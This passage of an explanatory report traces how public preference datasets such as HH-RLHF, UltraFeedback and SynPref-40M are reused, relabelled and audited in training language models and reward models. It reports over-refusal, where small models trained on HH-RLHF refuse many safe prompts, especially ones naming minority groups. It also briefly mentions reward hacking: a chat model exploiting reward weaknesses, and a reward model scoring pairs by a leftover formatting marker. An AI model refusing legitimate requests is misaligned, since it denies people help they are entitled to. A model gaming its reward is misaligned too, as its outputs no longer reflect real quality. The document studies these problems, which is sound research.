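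The seven public datasets contain about 1.5 million comparisons in total, slightly more than Meta's own data, and over two-thirds of them come from Stack Exchange votes. Meta first used the public data to start training its reward models while it waited for its own annotators' comparisons. It kept using the data because its experiments showed no harm, and because varied data might stop the chat model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of its safety data and the public data. It trained the safety reward model mainly on its own safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with 10% helpfulness data.

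Some of these counts are much lower than those of the original releases. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a release of 19,578 comparisons, some of them ties. Meta needed a winner for every pair, so it may have dropped the ties. The Stanford dataset shrank from about 385,000 pairs to 74,882. Readers therefore can't tell from a dataset's name in a report which pairs a model learned from.

Meta also tested its reward models on public data. The helpfulness model picked the answer people preferred 72.0% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80.0% on Stanford's, but only 63.2% on Meta's own data, which compared answers from Llama 2 models. Its accuracy on the public sets overstated how well it could judge the answers Meta wanted to improve. Meta collected new comparisons from its latest models every week because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the answers change.

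Smaller teams couldn't afford to collect a million comparisons of their own. In October 2023 Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, Hugging Face used the highest-scoring of the four answers as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. A month later, the Allen Institute used the same dataset to train Tülu 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

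For Tülu 3 in 2024, the institute switched from reusing UltraFeedback's judgments to reusing its prompts and method. It took prompts from UltraFeedback and other collections, generated new answers with many models, and used GPT-4o to score them on UltraFeedback's four aspects. It published separate mixtures for different model sizes, partly because each mixture included answers from the model being trained.

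*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes an experiment that combined several routes. The researchers trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, then ran reinforcement learning on prompts from OpenAssistant and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for performance and safety.

### What recent open models reused

Hugging Face used both existing and new preference pairs to train SmolLM3, a small model it released in July 2025. For ordinary answers, it used the Tülu 3 preference data directly. For answers with written-out reasoning, it generated new pairs, with the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

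The Allen Institute used the same two Qwen models for Olmo 3 Think. No annotator compared the answers, so the labels rest on the assumption that the larger model usually reasons better. According to *Olmo 3*, the institute did without a judge because its earlier method needed answers from many different models, and few open models wrote out their reasoning. Training Olmo to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse, but training it to prefer those answers to poor ones helped. During this preference training, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2% to 70.7%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 83.9% to 80.6%.

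UltraFeedback supplied 16% of the 200,000 prompts in this stage of Olmo 3 Think's training, more than any source except WildChat. OpenAssistant supplied another 1,762. This stage did not use GPT-4's 2023 scores from UltraFeedback or the OpenAssistant volunteers' rankings.

The developers of the first Apertus model took prompts from the preference mixture for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 and divided them into ordinary and controversial questions. For the 380,537 ordinary prompts, they collected answers from five other models and from Apertus itself, and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. For the 72,698 controversial prompts, which included some from PRISM, they used a language model to judge the answers against a written charter, because they didn't trust existing datasets and reward models to reflect Swiss values on those subjects.

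*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a different source for the next version. Its developers started from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset released with Olmo 3, and discarded its answers and labels. After filtering, they had the prompts from 245,898 pairs, of which 21,226 came from UltraFeedback and 484 from OpenAssistant. A question that someone typed into ChatGPT in early 2023 could have passed from ShareGPT to UltraFeedback, then to Dolci, and then to Apertus 1.5.

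For the stored pairs, 24 models answered every prompt, and a large Qwen model scored the answers on the same four aspects GPT-4 had scored for UltraFeedback. These criteria dated from 2023, although the answers and scores were new. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The Qwen model also wrote some of the answers, including about 22% of the chosen ones, so it may have favored its own.

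Only the 70-billion-parameter version was trained on these stored pairs. Both versions then went through a stage in which the current model wrote several answers to each prompt and a smaller Qwen model picked the best and worst. In an experiment, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.2% on IFEval before preference training, 80.0% after training on stored pairs, and 86.1% after training on its own newly judged answers, which may explain why the developers preferred newly generated answers.

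For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA instead used the reward models described earlier, which were trained partly on HelpSteer3 and Arena votes. For Nemotron 3.5, it added newly collected preferences.

Direct training is still common in research papers, and new answers don't always give better results than old ones. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on an existing OLMo 2 preference mixture raised its average over seven tests by 3.2 percentage points. Five alternative datasets, each with new answers from a single pair of models, raised it by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The older mixture contains answers from more models, which may have mattered more than how recent the answers were.

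Researchers also retrain older models on newer data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Tülu 3 8B on Dolci-Instruct-DPO to study how a tendency to agree with users spreads.

Researchers who reuse a dataset directly can still be wrong about how it was labeled. The paper on the 2026 chatbot experiment calls its copy of UltraFeedback "human-labeled", but GPT-4 assigned the scores, as *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) states.

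### Skywork-Reward-V2: 40 million existing pairs

The largest documented merger is SynPref-40M, which Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI built from 40 million public preference pairs. More than 99% of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models. The team first tried to keep only the prompts and generate new answers, but found this too expensive at that scale. It also wanted to show that existing pairs were more useful than their poor results suggested.

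Those results were indeed poor. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each popular dataset and averaged its scores on seven tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B preference mixture | 69.4 |
| All the datasets combined | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback, reformatted | 68.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B mixture | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 61.7 |
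| HH-RLHF harmlessness and red-team data | 44.8 |

Combining all the datasets did slightly worse than using the best one alone. UltraFeedback also did slightly better than HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA had presented as two generations newer. The datasets differ in size, so this doesn't show which has better labels, but it helps explain why researchers keep reusing UltraFeedback. The last row fits Anthropic's finding that reward models trained on only one of its two tasks did badly on the other.

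The Arena result also shows a danger of testing on reused data. The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes had the highest PPE Preference score in the comparison, 69.4, but one of the lower overall averages. PPE Preference comes from Arena votes too, so a model can do well on it by learning what Arena visitors like.

Liu and colleagues then sorted the 40 million pairs in two stages. In the first, people and language models worked together on about a million pairs, including all those with original human labels. This stage began with an earlier Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs and ran for eight rounds.

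1. Language models described each pair. They noted the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain, and wrote guidelines for that particular pair.
2. Annotators checked some of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. These pairs became the "gold" set, and those that language models had labelled became the "silver" set.
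3. The team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set.
4. For gold pairs that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, the team retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
5. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs and combined their votes. Their instructions included similar pairs with human labels as examples.

The number of retrieved pairs, k, depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice:

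k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

The brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, the team retrieved up to four similar pairs. At 0.9, it retrieved only one. This focused the labelling on subjects where the reward model was weak.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At their usual pace of 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week, they would have made roughly 80,000 to 120,000, a tiny fraction of the full dataset.

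The second stage covered the remaining 39 million or so pairs without further human checks. A pair kept its recorded label if the best reward model from the first stage gave that label a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-verified pairs alone. It kept pairs whose original label agreed with that model and with either the first-stage model or the language-model judges. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labelling.

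Liu and colleagues kept 26 million pairs for the main models and set aside 14 million. The best of these reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on the seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, with 70 billion. Sorting mattered more than quantity. In an earlier version, adding 12 million unsorted pairs to the initial 80,000 brought no improvement, but about 290,000 sorted pairs were enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model.

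In a test of a single round, human filtering raised the average by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

Many doubtful labels probably remain. When people checked a random sample of the pairs kept in the second stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels. At that rate, they would dispute about 3.6 million of the 26 million. The team also trained an experimental model on the rejected pairs with their labels reversed, and its average rose to 88.6. People agreed with 92% of the reversals they checked, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong or at least unpopular.

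### How old judgments reach a model that never saw them

A pair can influence a model years later without appearing in that model's training data. Suppose the invented pair about the landlord's deposit was among the 26 million. The reward model would learn to score Answer A, which gives practical advice, above Answer B, which only recommends a lawyer. Because it learns general patterns, it would also become a little more likely to score practical advice higher on other subjects.

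In 2025 the Apertus team might then have used the reward model to score two new answers about a cancelled flight. If the more practical answer scored higher, Apertus would have learned to write answers like that. The team's files would show the flight question, the models that answered it and the reward model's name, but not the deposit question or the annotator who had preferred Answer A two years earlier.

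A single preference pair among millions has very little effect, but the reward model can have a large one. Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model with several reward models and compared the results on four chat tests. The Llama model averaged 33.2 before reinforcement learning, 31.6 after training with an older Skywork reward model, and 40.9 after training with the best new one. The experiment doesn't show how much any one dataset contributed. The judgments in SynPref-40M are also a mixture of old and new, because language models mostly from 2024 and 2025 relabelled part of it.

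### Reuse by model generation

The table brings together the documented cases. It gives the dataset that each developer took, which may itself contain older ones.

| Dataset | Later user | Year | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, WebGPT and four others | *Llama 2* | 2023 | Merged with new data for reward models; testing |
| UltraFeedback | Zephyr-7B | 2023 | Direct training |
| UltraFeedback | Tülu 2 | 2023 | Direct training |
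| UltraFeedback and others | Tülu 3 | 2024 | Prompts with new answers |
| HH-RLHF | *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | 2024 | Reward model |
| Chatbot Arena votes | PPE Preference | 2024 | Testing |
| Over 40 public sources | Liu and colleagues | 2025 | Merged and partly relabelled |
| Tülu 3 preference data | SmolLM3 | 2025 | Direct training, for answers without reasoning |
| OLMo 2 preference mixture | *Apertus* | 2025 | Prompts with new answers |
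| SynPref-40M | *Apertus* | 2025 | Reward model |
| UltraFeedback, OpenAssistant and others | *Olmo 3* | 2025 | Prompts with new answers |
| HelpSteer3 and Arena votes | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2025 | Reward model |
| HH-RLHF | *Rufus-Air* | 2026 | Prompts with new answers |
| Dolci-Instruct-DPO | *Apertus 1.5* | 2026 | Prompts with new answers |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned copy | *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* | 2026 | Direct training |

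The large open models in this small sample have moved away from training directly on old preference pairs since 2023. The sample leaves out closed models and can't be used to estimate how common each route is overall. Direct training may be much more common among small projects that publish no report.

### Why downloads and citations don't measure use

Hugging Face shows how many times users downloaded each dataset in the past month. These counts measure requests for files rather than use in training. One team may download a dataset hundreds of times while testing its software and never train a model on it. Another may save a single copy and use it for years.

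Copies make download counts an even less reliable measure of reuse. UltraFeedback exists in its original form, in Argilla's cleaned version, in reformatted versions and inside larger mixtures, each with its own count. A developer who downloads Dolci-Instruct-DPO gets thousands of UltraFeedback prompts without adding to UltraFeedback's total. Developers can also score answers with Skywork-Reward-V2 without downloading any preference pairs.

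Citations have a similar weakness, because researchers cite a dataset not only when they train on it but also when they test on it, criticize it or mention it as background. To find out how others had used HH-RLHF, its auditors had to read 100 of the papers that cite it. Citations can also miss some uses, since a developer who uses a merged dataset may cite only that dataset and not the original ones it contains.

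## What errors have been found in the labels, and how did they spread?

For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 100 papers citing HH-RLHF and also checked the data itself. They focused on the harmlessness part, in which the chosen reply is the one that crowdworkers did not mark as more harmful. They took a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations, about 4,200, and sorted the chosen versions by what the model had done.

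| Category | Share | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to answer: writes nonsense, repeats the request or doesn't understand it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority |

The first row describes how a developer would want a safer model to behave, but it covers fewer than one conversation in eight. In a typical unhelpful case, a user asks for a list of perverse words and the model replies with an unfilled placeholder. The worker sensibly preferred this to an actual list, but the reply was harmless only because the model was too weak to answer.

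### When the better answer is still a bad one

A harmful chosen answer isn't always a labeling error. Anthropic asked workers only which reply was more harmful, so when both were bad, even a careful worker marked a bad reply as chosen. In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective suggests framing a homeless man for murder. In the chosen reply, the model asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead. In the rejected reply, it proposes also accusing the man of an earlier killing. The label is defensible, but a chatbot should give neither reply.

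The 43.7% is therefore not an error rate, and Chehbouni and colleagues don't present it as one. They did not question the workers' idea of harm and checked only whether the chosen reply was acceptable on its own. The two versions of a conversation also share their earlier turns, and Anthropic's procedure continued each time from the more harmful reply, so some of the harmful text may predate the worker's choice.

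The damage from such pairs depends on the training method. A reward model learns from the difference between two scores, so it can learn that one reply is worse without learning that the other is good. But many recipes begin by training the language model to imitate the chosen answers, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for public datasets. In that step the model learns to write the less harmful reply, even if that reply is also bad.

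The audit's own labels are imperfect. One of the paper's authors labelled each conversation, and usually nobody checked the label. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, agreement between the two sets of labels was only 0.50 (Cohen's kappa). One author called a reply harmful because it expressed a wish that Black Lives Matter were less confrontational, while another found the same reply acceptable. But each category's share hardly changed, so the totals are more reliable than the individual labels.

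Some of the prompts weren't harmful. The auditors found one question about the noises dinosaurs made and another about what to write in alphabet soup among questions about robbery and rape. The file doesn't record how serious each case is, so a developer who trains on it gives the harmless questions the same weight as the harmful ones.

In BeaverTails, a safety dataset of more than 300,000 pairs built from Anthropic's data, annotators judged a similar share of the preferred answers, 45%, to be harmful. They checked every answer against 14 kinds of harm, and the dataset, unlike HH-RLHF, includes the results, so a developer can remove pairs with harmful preferred answers.

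### What three small models learned from HH-RLHF

To see what a model would learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose old models without extensive safety training so that any new refusals would come from HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers for one pass through the data, then trained it with DPO for two more. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness data, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

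The team then tested the models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of them worded to sound dangerous.

| Model | Training data | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 61% | 34% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 49% | 23% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 44% | 16% |
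| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 39% | 17% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1% | 0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 63% | 26% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 59% | 21% |

Training on the full dataset had some of the effects Anthropic intended. All three models refused far more unsafe requests, and they wrote toxic text less often on a separate test. But GPT-2 also refused a third of the safe requests, and some of the models' refusals merely expressed confusion. When asked about the process for terminating a contract, Pythia apologized and said it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone.

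This affects the 61% figure as well. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a confused apology could be counted as a refusal. The figure therefore probably overstates how often GPT-2 refused for safety reasons. Because 44.5% of the chosen answers were failures of this sort, a model that imitates them would probably copy the failures too.

Refusal rates also differed between groups of people. The team took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, half of them safe, and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". In HH-RLHF, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness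 prompts. A model can therefore lower its loss by treating words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" as signs of danger.

Results from the filtered dataset partly support that explanation. Removing the identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for GPT-2 and OPT but not for Pythia. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement comes from the models refusing less overall.

None of this shows what a 2026 model would learn from the same pairs. A model that can already interpret the question about the contract may be less likely to imitate confusion, and large developers rarely train on these answers any more. But the prompts can cause problems too. For *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's researchers found that training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made the model worse at other tasks, especially coding, so they checked the prompts for validity and kept only 75,815 of 112,052.

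### How later papers described the problem

The survey of 100 papers helps explain why these faults attracted little attention. Chehbouni and colleagues excluded four of the papers, and only 16 of the others had used the data. Eight used it for safety work and eight to compare training algorithms. The content of the pairs matters little in those comparisons, as long as every algorithm gets the same ones. Most of the remaining papers cited Anthropic's paper as background.

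About half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as a necessary consequence of safety. Bai and colleagues had described it more modestly, as a possible limitation of their data. The two aims do sometimes conflict, since the most helpful answer to someone planning a poisoning is harmful. But a model that refuses an innocent question because it contains the word "Hispanic" becomes less helpful without preventing harm, and Chehbouni and colleagues reasonably blame the data for such refusals. Their sample of papers came from Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which favors heavily cited papers, so it is better evidence about 2022 to 2024 than about current use.

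### Checking five datasets with a reward model

Few teams have time to read thousands of conversations, so Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model called FsfairX. They scored both answers in every pair of five public datasets and counted how often the chosen answer got the higher score. This happened in only 70 to 80% of pairs in four of the datasets: the Tülu 3 preference mixture, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and a popular compilation called the ORPO mix. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers had planted bugs in the rejected programs, so there was rarely any doubt about which program was better.

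It is tempting to conclude that 20 to 30% of the labels are wrong, but the reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose a label is right with probability p, the reward model is right with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a reward model agrees with 75% of the labels, the share of labels that are wrong depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is always right, a quarter of the labels are wrong. If it is right 80% of the time, about 8% are wrong, and if it is right 75% of the time, every label could be correct. The reward models that Cui and colleagues tested on human choices were right 65 to 74% of the time, so this much disagreement would be unsurprising even with excellent labels.

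The mistakes are also probably related, because FsfairX itself learned from public preference data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the paper that introduced it, lists its training data as a mixture of HH-RLHF, the Stanford forum votes, UltraFeedback and OpenAI's summary comparisons. When Djuhera and colleagues use FsfairX to check UltraFeedback, they are partly comparing GPT-4's labels with a model that learned from GPT-4's labels, which would tend to raise agreement and hide shared errors. The Tülu 3 mixture has the same problem because it overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback. For HelpSteer2, however, a disagreement may only mean that NVIDIA's annotators had different standards from Anthropic's crowdworkers, Reddit users and GPT-4.

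Djuhera and colleagues call the reward model independent. They repeated the check on two datasets with a reward model from Skywork and got a similar spread of scores. But Skywork's model was also trained on public preference data, so the second check doesn't remove the circularity.

Some of the disagreement comes simply from how the pairs were made. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues made pairs by averaging the five ratings. An answer could therefore win by being longer and more complicated, and such a win is weak evidence about the annotators' judgment. In UltraFeedback, the two answers in some pairs have the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

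### Does removing disputed pairs help?

Training results are better evidence, because most of the tests have known answers and no reward model scores them. Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on each dataset with DPO, using the same settings, and averaged their scores on 14 tests. They also built their own mixture, UltraMix.

| Training data | Size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
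|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 272,898 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

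All five existing datasets improved both models on average, even with their disputed labels left in. Code-Preference-Pairs had the labels that agreed most with the reward model, but it gave Llama the smallest gain, mainly because it covers only programming.

The first version of UltraMix drew on all five datasets. The team removed duplicates and kept a pair only if its prompt was well written and not trivially easy, and its chosen answer had a high enough score and outscored the rejected one. This mixture was 37% smaller than Tülu 3's. Models trained on it did slightly better on average, but worse at programming and at following precise instructions. The filter had removed too many ordinary requests for information. The team then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and another 3,000 on information and reasoning, some of them with only average prompts.

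Most of UltraMix's lead over the Tülu 3 mixture comes from the 20,000 pairs added after the first version. For Llama, the first version led by 0.2 points, and the added pairs contributed another 1.9. For Qwen, the figures are 0.9 and 1.6. The final version was also the best choice for six other open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of the labels, Djuhera and colleagues removed every pair from HelpSteer3 in which FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher. HelpSteer3 came out after FsfairX, so it can't have been in the reward model's training data. The average rose by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. When they instead kept only the pairs with the largest score gaps, the average fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. The reward model's scores do seem to help identify bad pairs, but removing those pairs brings a modest gain.

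### How much random noise a reward model tolerates

An older experiment suggests why the gain is modest. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 30% of pairs in four public datasets, then trained reward models on the altered data. The models had 350 million to 7 billion parameters and all dated from 2023 or earlier. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy on the same dataset.

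| Dataset | Lowest of four models | Highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 84.9% | 94.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 78.9% | 92.7% |

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. If annotators would prefer Answer A to Answer B 90% of the time and 30% of the labels are swapped, A wins in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the records. A reward model fitted to them still ranks A first, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. Accuracy barely changes because it depends only on the ranking. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models, whose predictions drifted towards 50% as the noise grew but didn't reverse. A policy trained with such a reward model would receive a weaker signal, which accuracy doesn't measure.

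Predictions collapsed faster for HH-RLHF than for UltraFeedback, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. The two responses in each HH-RLHF pair are also much more alike, so a reward model can learn less from each pair. The highest HH-RLHF figure comes from the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already trained partly on the same data, and the lowest comes from the base Llama 2 model of the same size.

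Random label swaps do limited harm because they go in both directions and largely cancel out, unlike errors that always go in the same direction. The two best-documented errors in public preference data since 2023 include such one-directional faults.

### The wrong scores in UltraFeedback

Hugging Face made Zephyr's pairs from the overall scores that GPT-4 had given along with its written critiques, not from the four aspect scores.

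Argilla, a data annotation company, found the fault while preparing the same data for its own model, Notus. Its staff loaded the pairs into a viewer and sorted them by the chosen answer's rating, highest first. Several of the top answers were plainly bad, and GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative, but their overall score was 10, the maximum. A 1 recorded as a 10 would produce this pattern, though Argilla doesn't give the cause.

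Hugging Face made the damage worse by marking the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. If four answers had true scores of 1, 6, 7 and 8 but the 1 was recorded as a 10, the worst answer would be marked as chosen, and Zephyr would learn to prefer it to a better one. The same mistake would matter much less in a dataset used only for its average scores.

Argilla quickly found hundreds of such cases, reported them to UltraFeedback's makers and the Zephyr team, and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, at most about 3% of the dataset's 63,967 prompts. While working on a correction, Argilla made new pairs from the average of the four aspect scores, which changed the chosen answer in about half of all pairs.

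Nearly all the changes behind this 50% must come from using a different rule, because two thousand bad scores can't change the winner for some 30,000 prompts. The figure is therefore not an error rate. GPT-4 often ranked different answers first in its two sets of scores, even where the scores were recorded correctly. The faulty scores may also help explain why, as described earlier, reward models trained on the aspect scores did better than those trained on the overall scores. Argilla considered it an open question which kind of score would work better after the correction.

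The new pairs made only a small difference to the trained model. Notus follows Zephyr's recipe in everything except the preference data.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.2 | 52.9 |

The second problem involved TruthfulQA, one of the seven academic tests. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out that UltraFeedback's prompts include TruthfulQA questions, so models trained on the dataset were tested on questions from their training data. Argilla hadn't known this when it trained Notus. It added a warning that both models' TruthfulQA scores were probably inaccurate and promised to remove the questions from later versions.

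Notus leads Zephyr by 0.7 points with TruthfulQA included and by 1.4 points on the other six tests, so the contaminated test had hidden part of the improvement. No one had mislabelled the data. The prompts were legitimate training data and became a problem only when someone used TruthfulQA to grade a model trained on them. The binarized copies had also circulated more widely than the paper that listed their sources.

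Argilla published its version as a separate dataset, which helps people who download it but doesn't fix the older copies or the models already trained on them.

### What went into Skywork's 80,000 pairs

The other well-documented case began with a mixture of datasets. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried to show that a small, carefully selected collection could beat mixtures of 700,000 pairs. They kept 81,973 of about 378,000 public pairs.

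| Source | Pairs | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight models | People |
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3) | 2,030 | Llama 3 70B | ArmoRM |
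| Magpie Air | 42 | Llama 3 8B | ArmoRM |

Only 17% of the pairs have human labels, and a single reward model, ArmoRM, supplied 73% of the labels. ArmoRM often scored answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from the 70-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues considered this a bias, so before selecting pairs they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older large model. This changed which pairs they selected but not ArmoRM's ranking within each pair.

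The selection worked by the standard of the time. In October 2024 the team's larger reward model was first on RewardBench.

### How RewardBench questions reached the training data

Nathan Lambert, whose team maintains RewardBench, then found that the collection contained some RewardBench questions. Lambert posted the evidence on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the username natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The questions probably reached the collection in five steps.

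1. RewardBench's makers took some of their questions from older collections. One of these, LLMBar, had in turn borrowed from Alpaca, a popular training set.
2. Meta probably trained Llama 3.1 on some of the same questions. Lambert regards this as likely but unproven.
3. Argilla used Llama 3.1 405B to create Magpie Ultra. In the Magpie method, a model receives only the opening of an empty conversation and makes up the user's question itself. Some of the questions it "made up" were apparently ones it had memorized.
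4. Liu and colleagues picked 27,785 Magpie Ultra pairs for their collection without knowing this.
5. They and others trained reward models on the collection and tested them on RewardBench.

Lambert wrote that contamination in a Magpie dataset was unexpected, since nobody had copied any questions into it. The script that found the overlap flags any run of seven or more words that two prompts share. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, nearly four-fifths of them in mathematics and programming. A seven-word match can be a coincidence, especially in such formulaic subjects, but some of the prompts were much the same throughout, including one for a personality game based on Twenty Questions.

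Liu and colleagues removed 4,957 Magpie Ultra pairs, which cut the collection from 81,973 pairs to 77,016. They also ran the script on two other popular datasets.

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

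In the last two rows, the cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 of the 673 test prompts still match something in the collection. Liu and colleagues consider the remaining matches scattered and probably benign. The results stayed virtually the same when they removed those pairs too.

Training on the cleaned data raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. The researchers had expected lower scores, which would have been the result if the overlap had helped. They guess that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. Overlapping prompts don't contain the right answers, so a reward model gains little from them unless the pairs also favor the same kind of answer as the test.

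Another fault in the same data suggests a further explanation. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that every rejected answer from Magpie Ultra in the Skywork collection contains a leftover formatting marker, of the kind that opens a turn in a chat, and that none of the chosen answers do. A reward model can get all these pairs right by looking for the marker, without learning anything about quality. The *RM-R1* team used the cleaned version of the collection, so removing the overlapping prompts hadn't fixed the fault, which still affected about 30% of the pairs. The team dropped the whole Magpie Ultra part.

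Results from the Skywork team's 2025 paper fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on Magpie Ultra alone, and it averaged 55.5 on seven tests, while models trained on three other Magpie datasets averaged 66 to 67. Even on RewardBench, some of whose prompts were in Magpie Ultra, it scored 68.1, against 87 to 88 for the other three. If the marker was the cause, removing 4,957 affected pairs could have improved the Skywork models for reasons unrelated to contamination. The retraining can't show whether it did, partly because the team also introduced a validation set to decide when to stop training.

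The collection was the starting point for selecting SynPref-40M, the 40 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2. Its faults could therefore have entered that model's training, although the later relabelling may have corrected many of them.

### Can public tests still measure reward models?

The success of Skywork-Reward-V2 led to a broader dispute. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) argues that scores on public tests no longer show how good a reward model is if its developers keep the training data private. The tests' questions and the chosen and rejected answers are free to download, so anyone can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and outsiders can't check for this without seeing the training data. Wang led the work on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, which competes with Skywork's data, but the paper includes an experiment that others can repeat.

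Several things made Wang suspicious. The new model beat earlier ones by a wide margin on nearly every test, even though some of the tests barely correlate with one another. A model with 8 billion parameters that answers in a single step did about as well on JudgeBench, a test of hard reasoning, as a much more expensive reasoning model from OpenAI. Skywork had not released the 40 million pairs. The gains from identical preference data were also 6.4 points larger on average with Llama 3.1 8B than with the newer Qwen3 8B, which might mean that Llama had already been trained on some of the test material.

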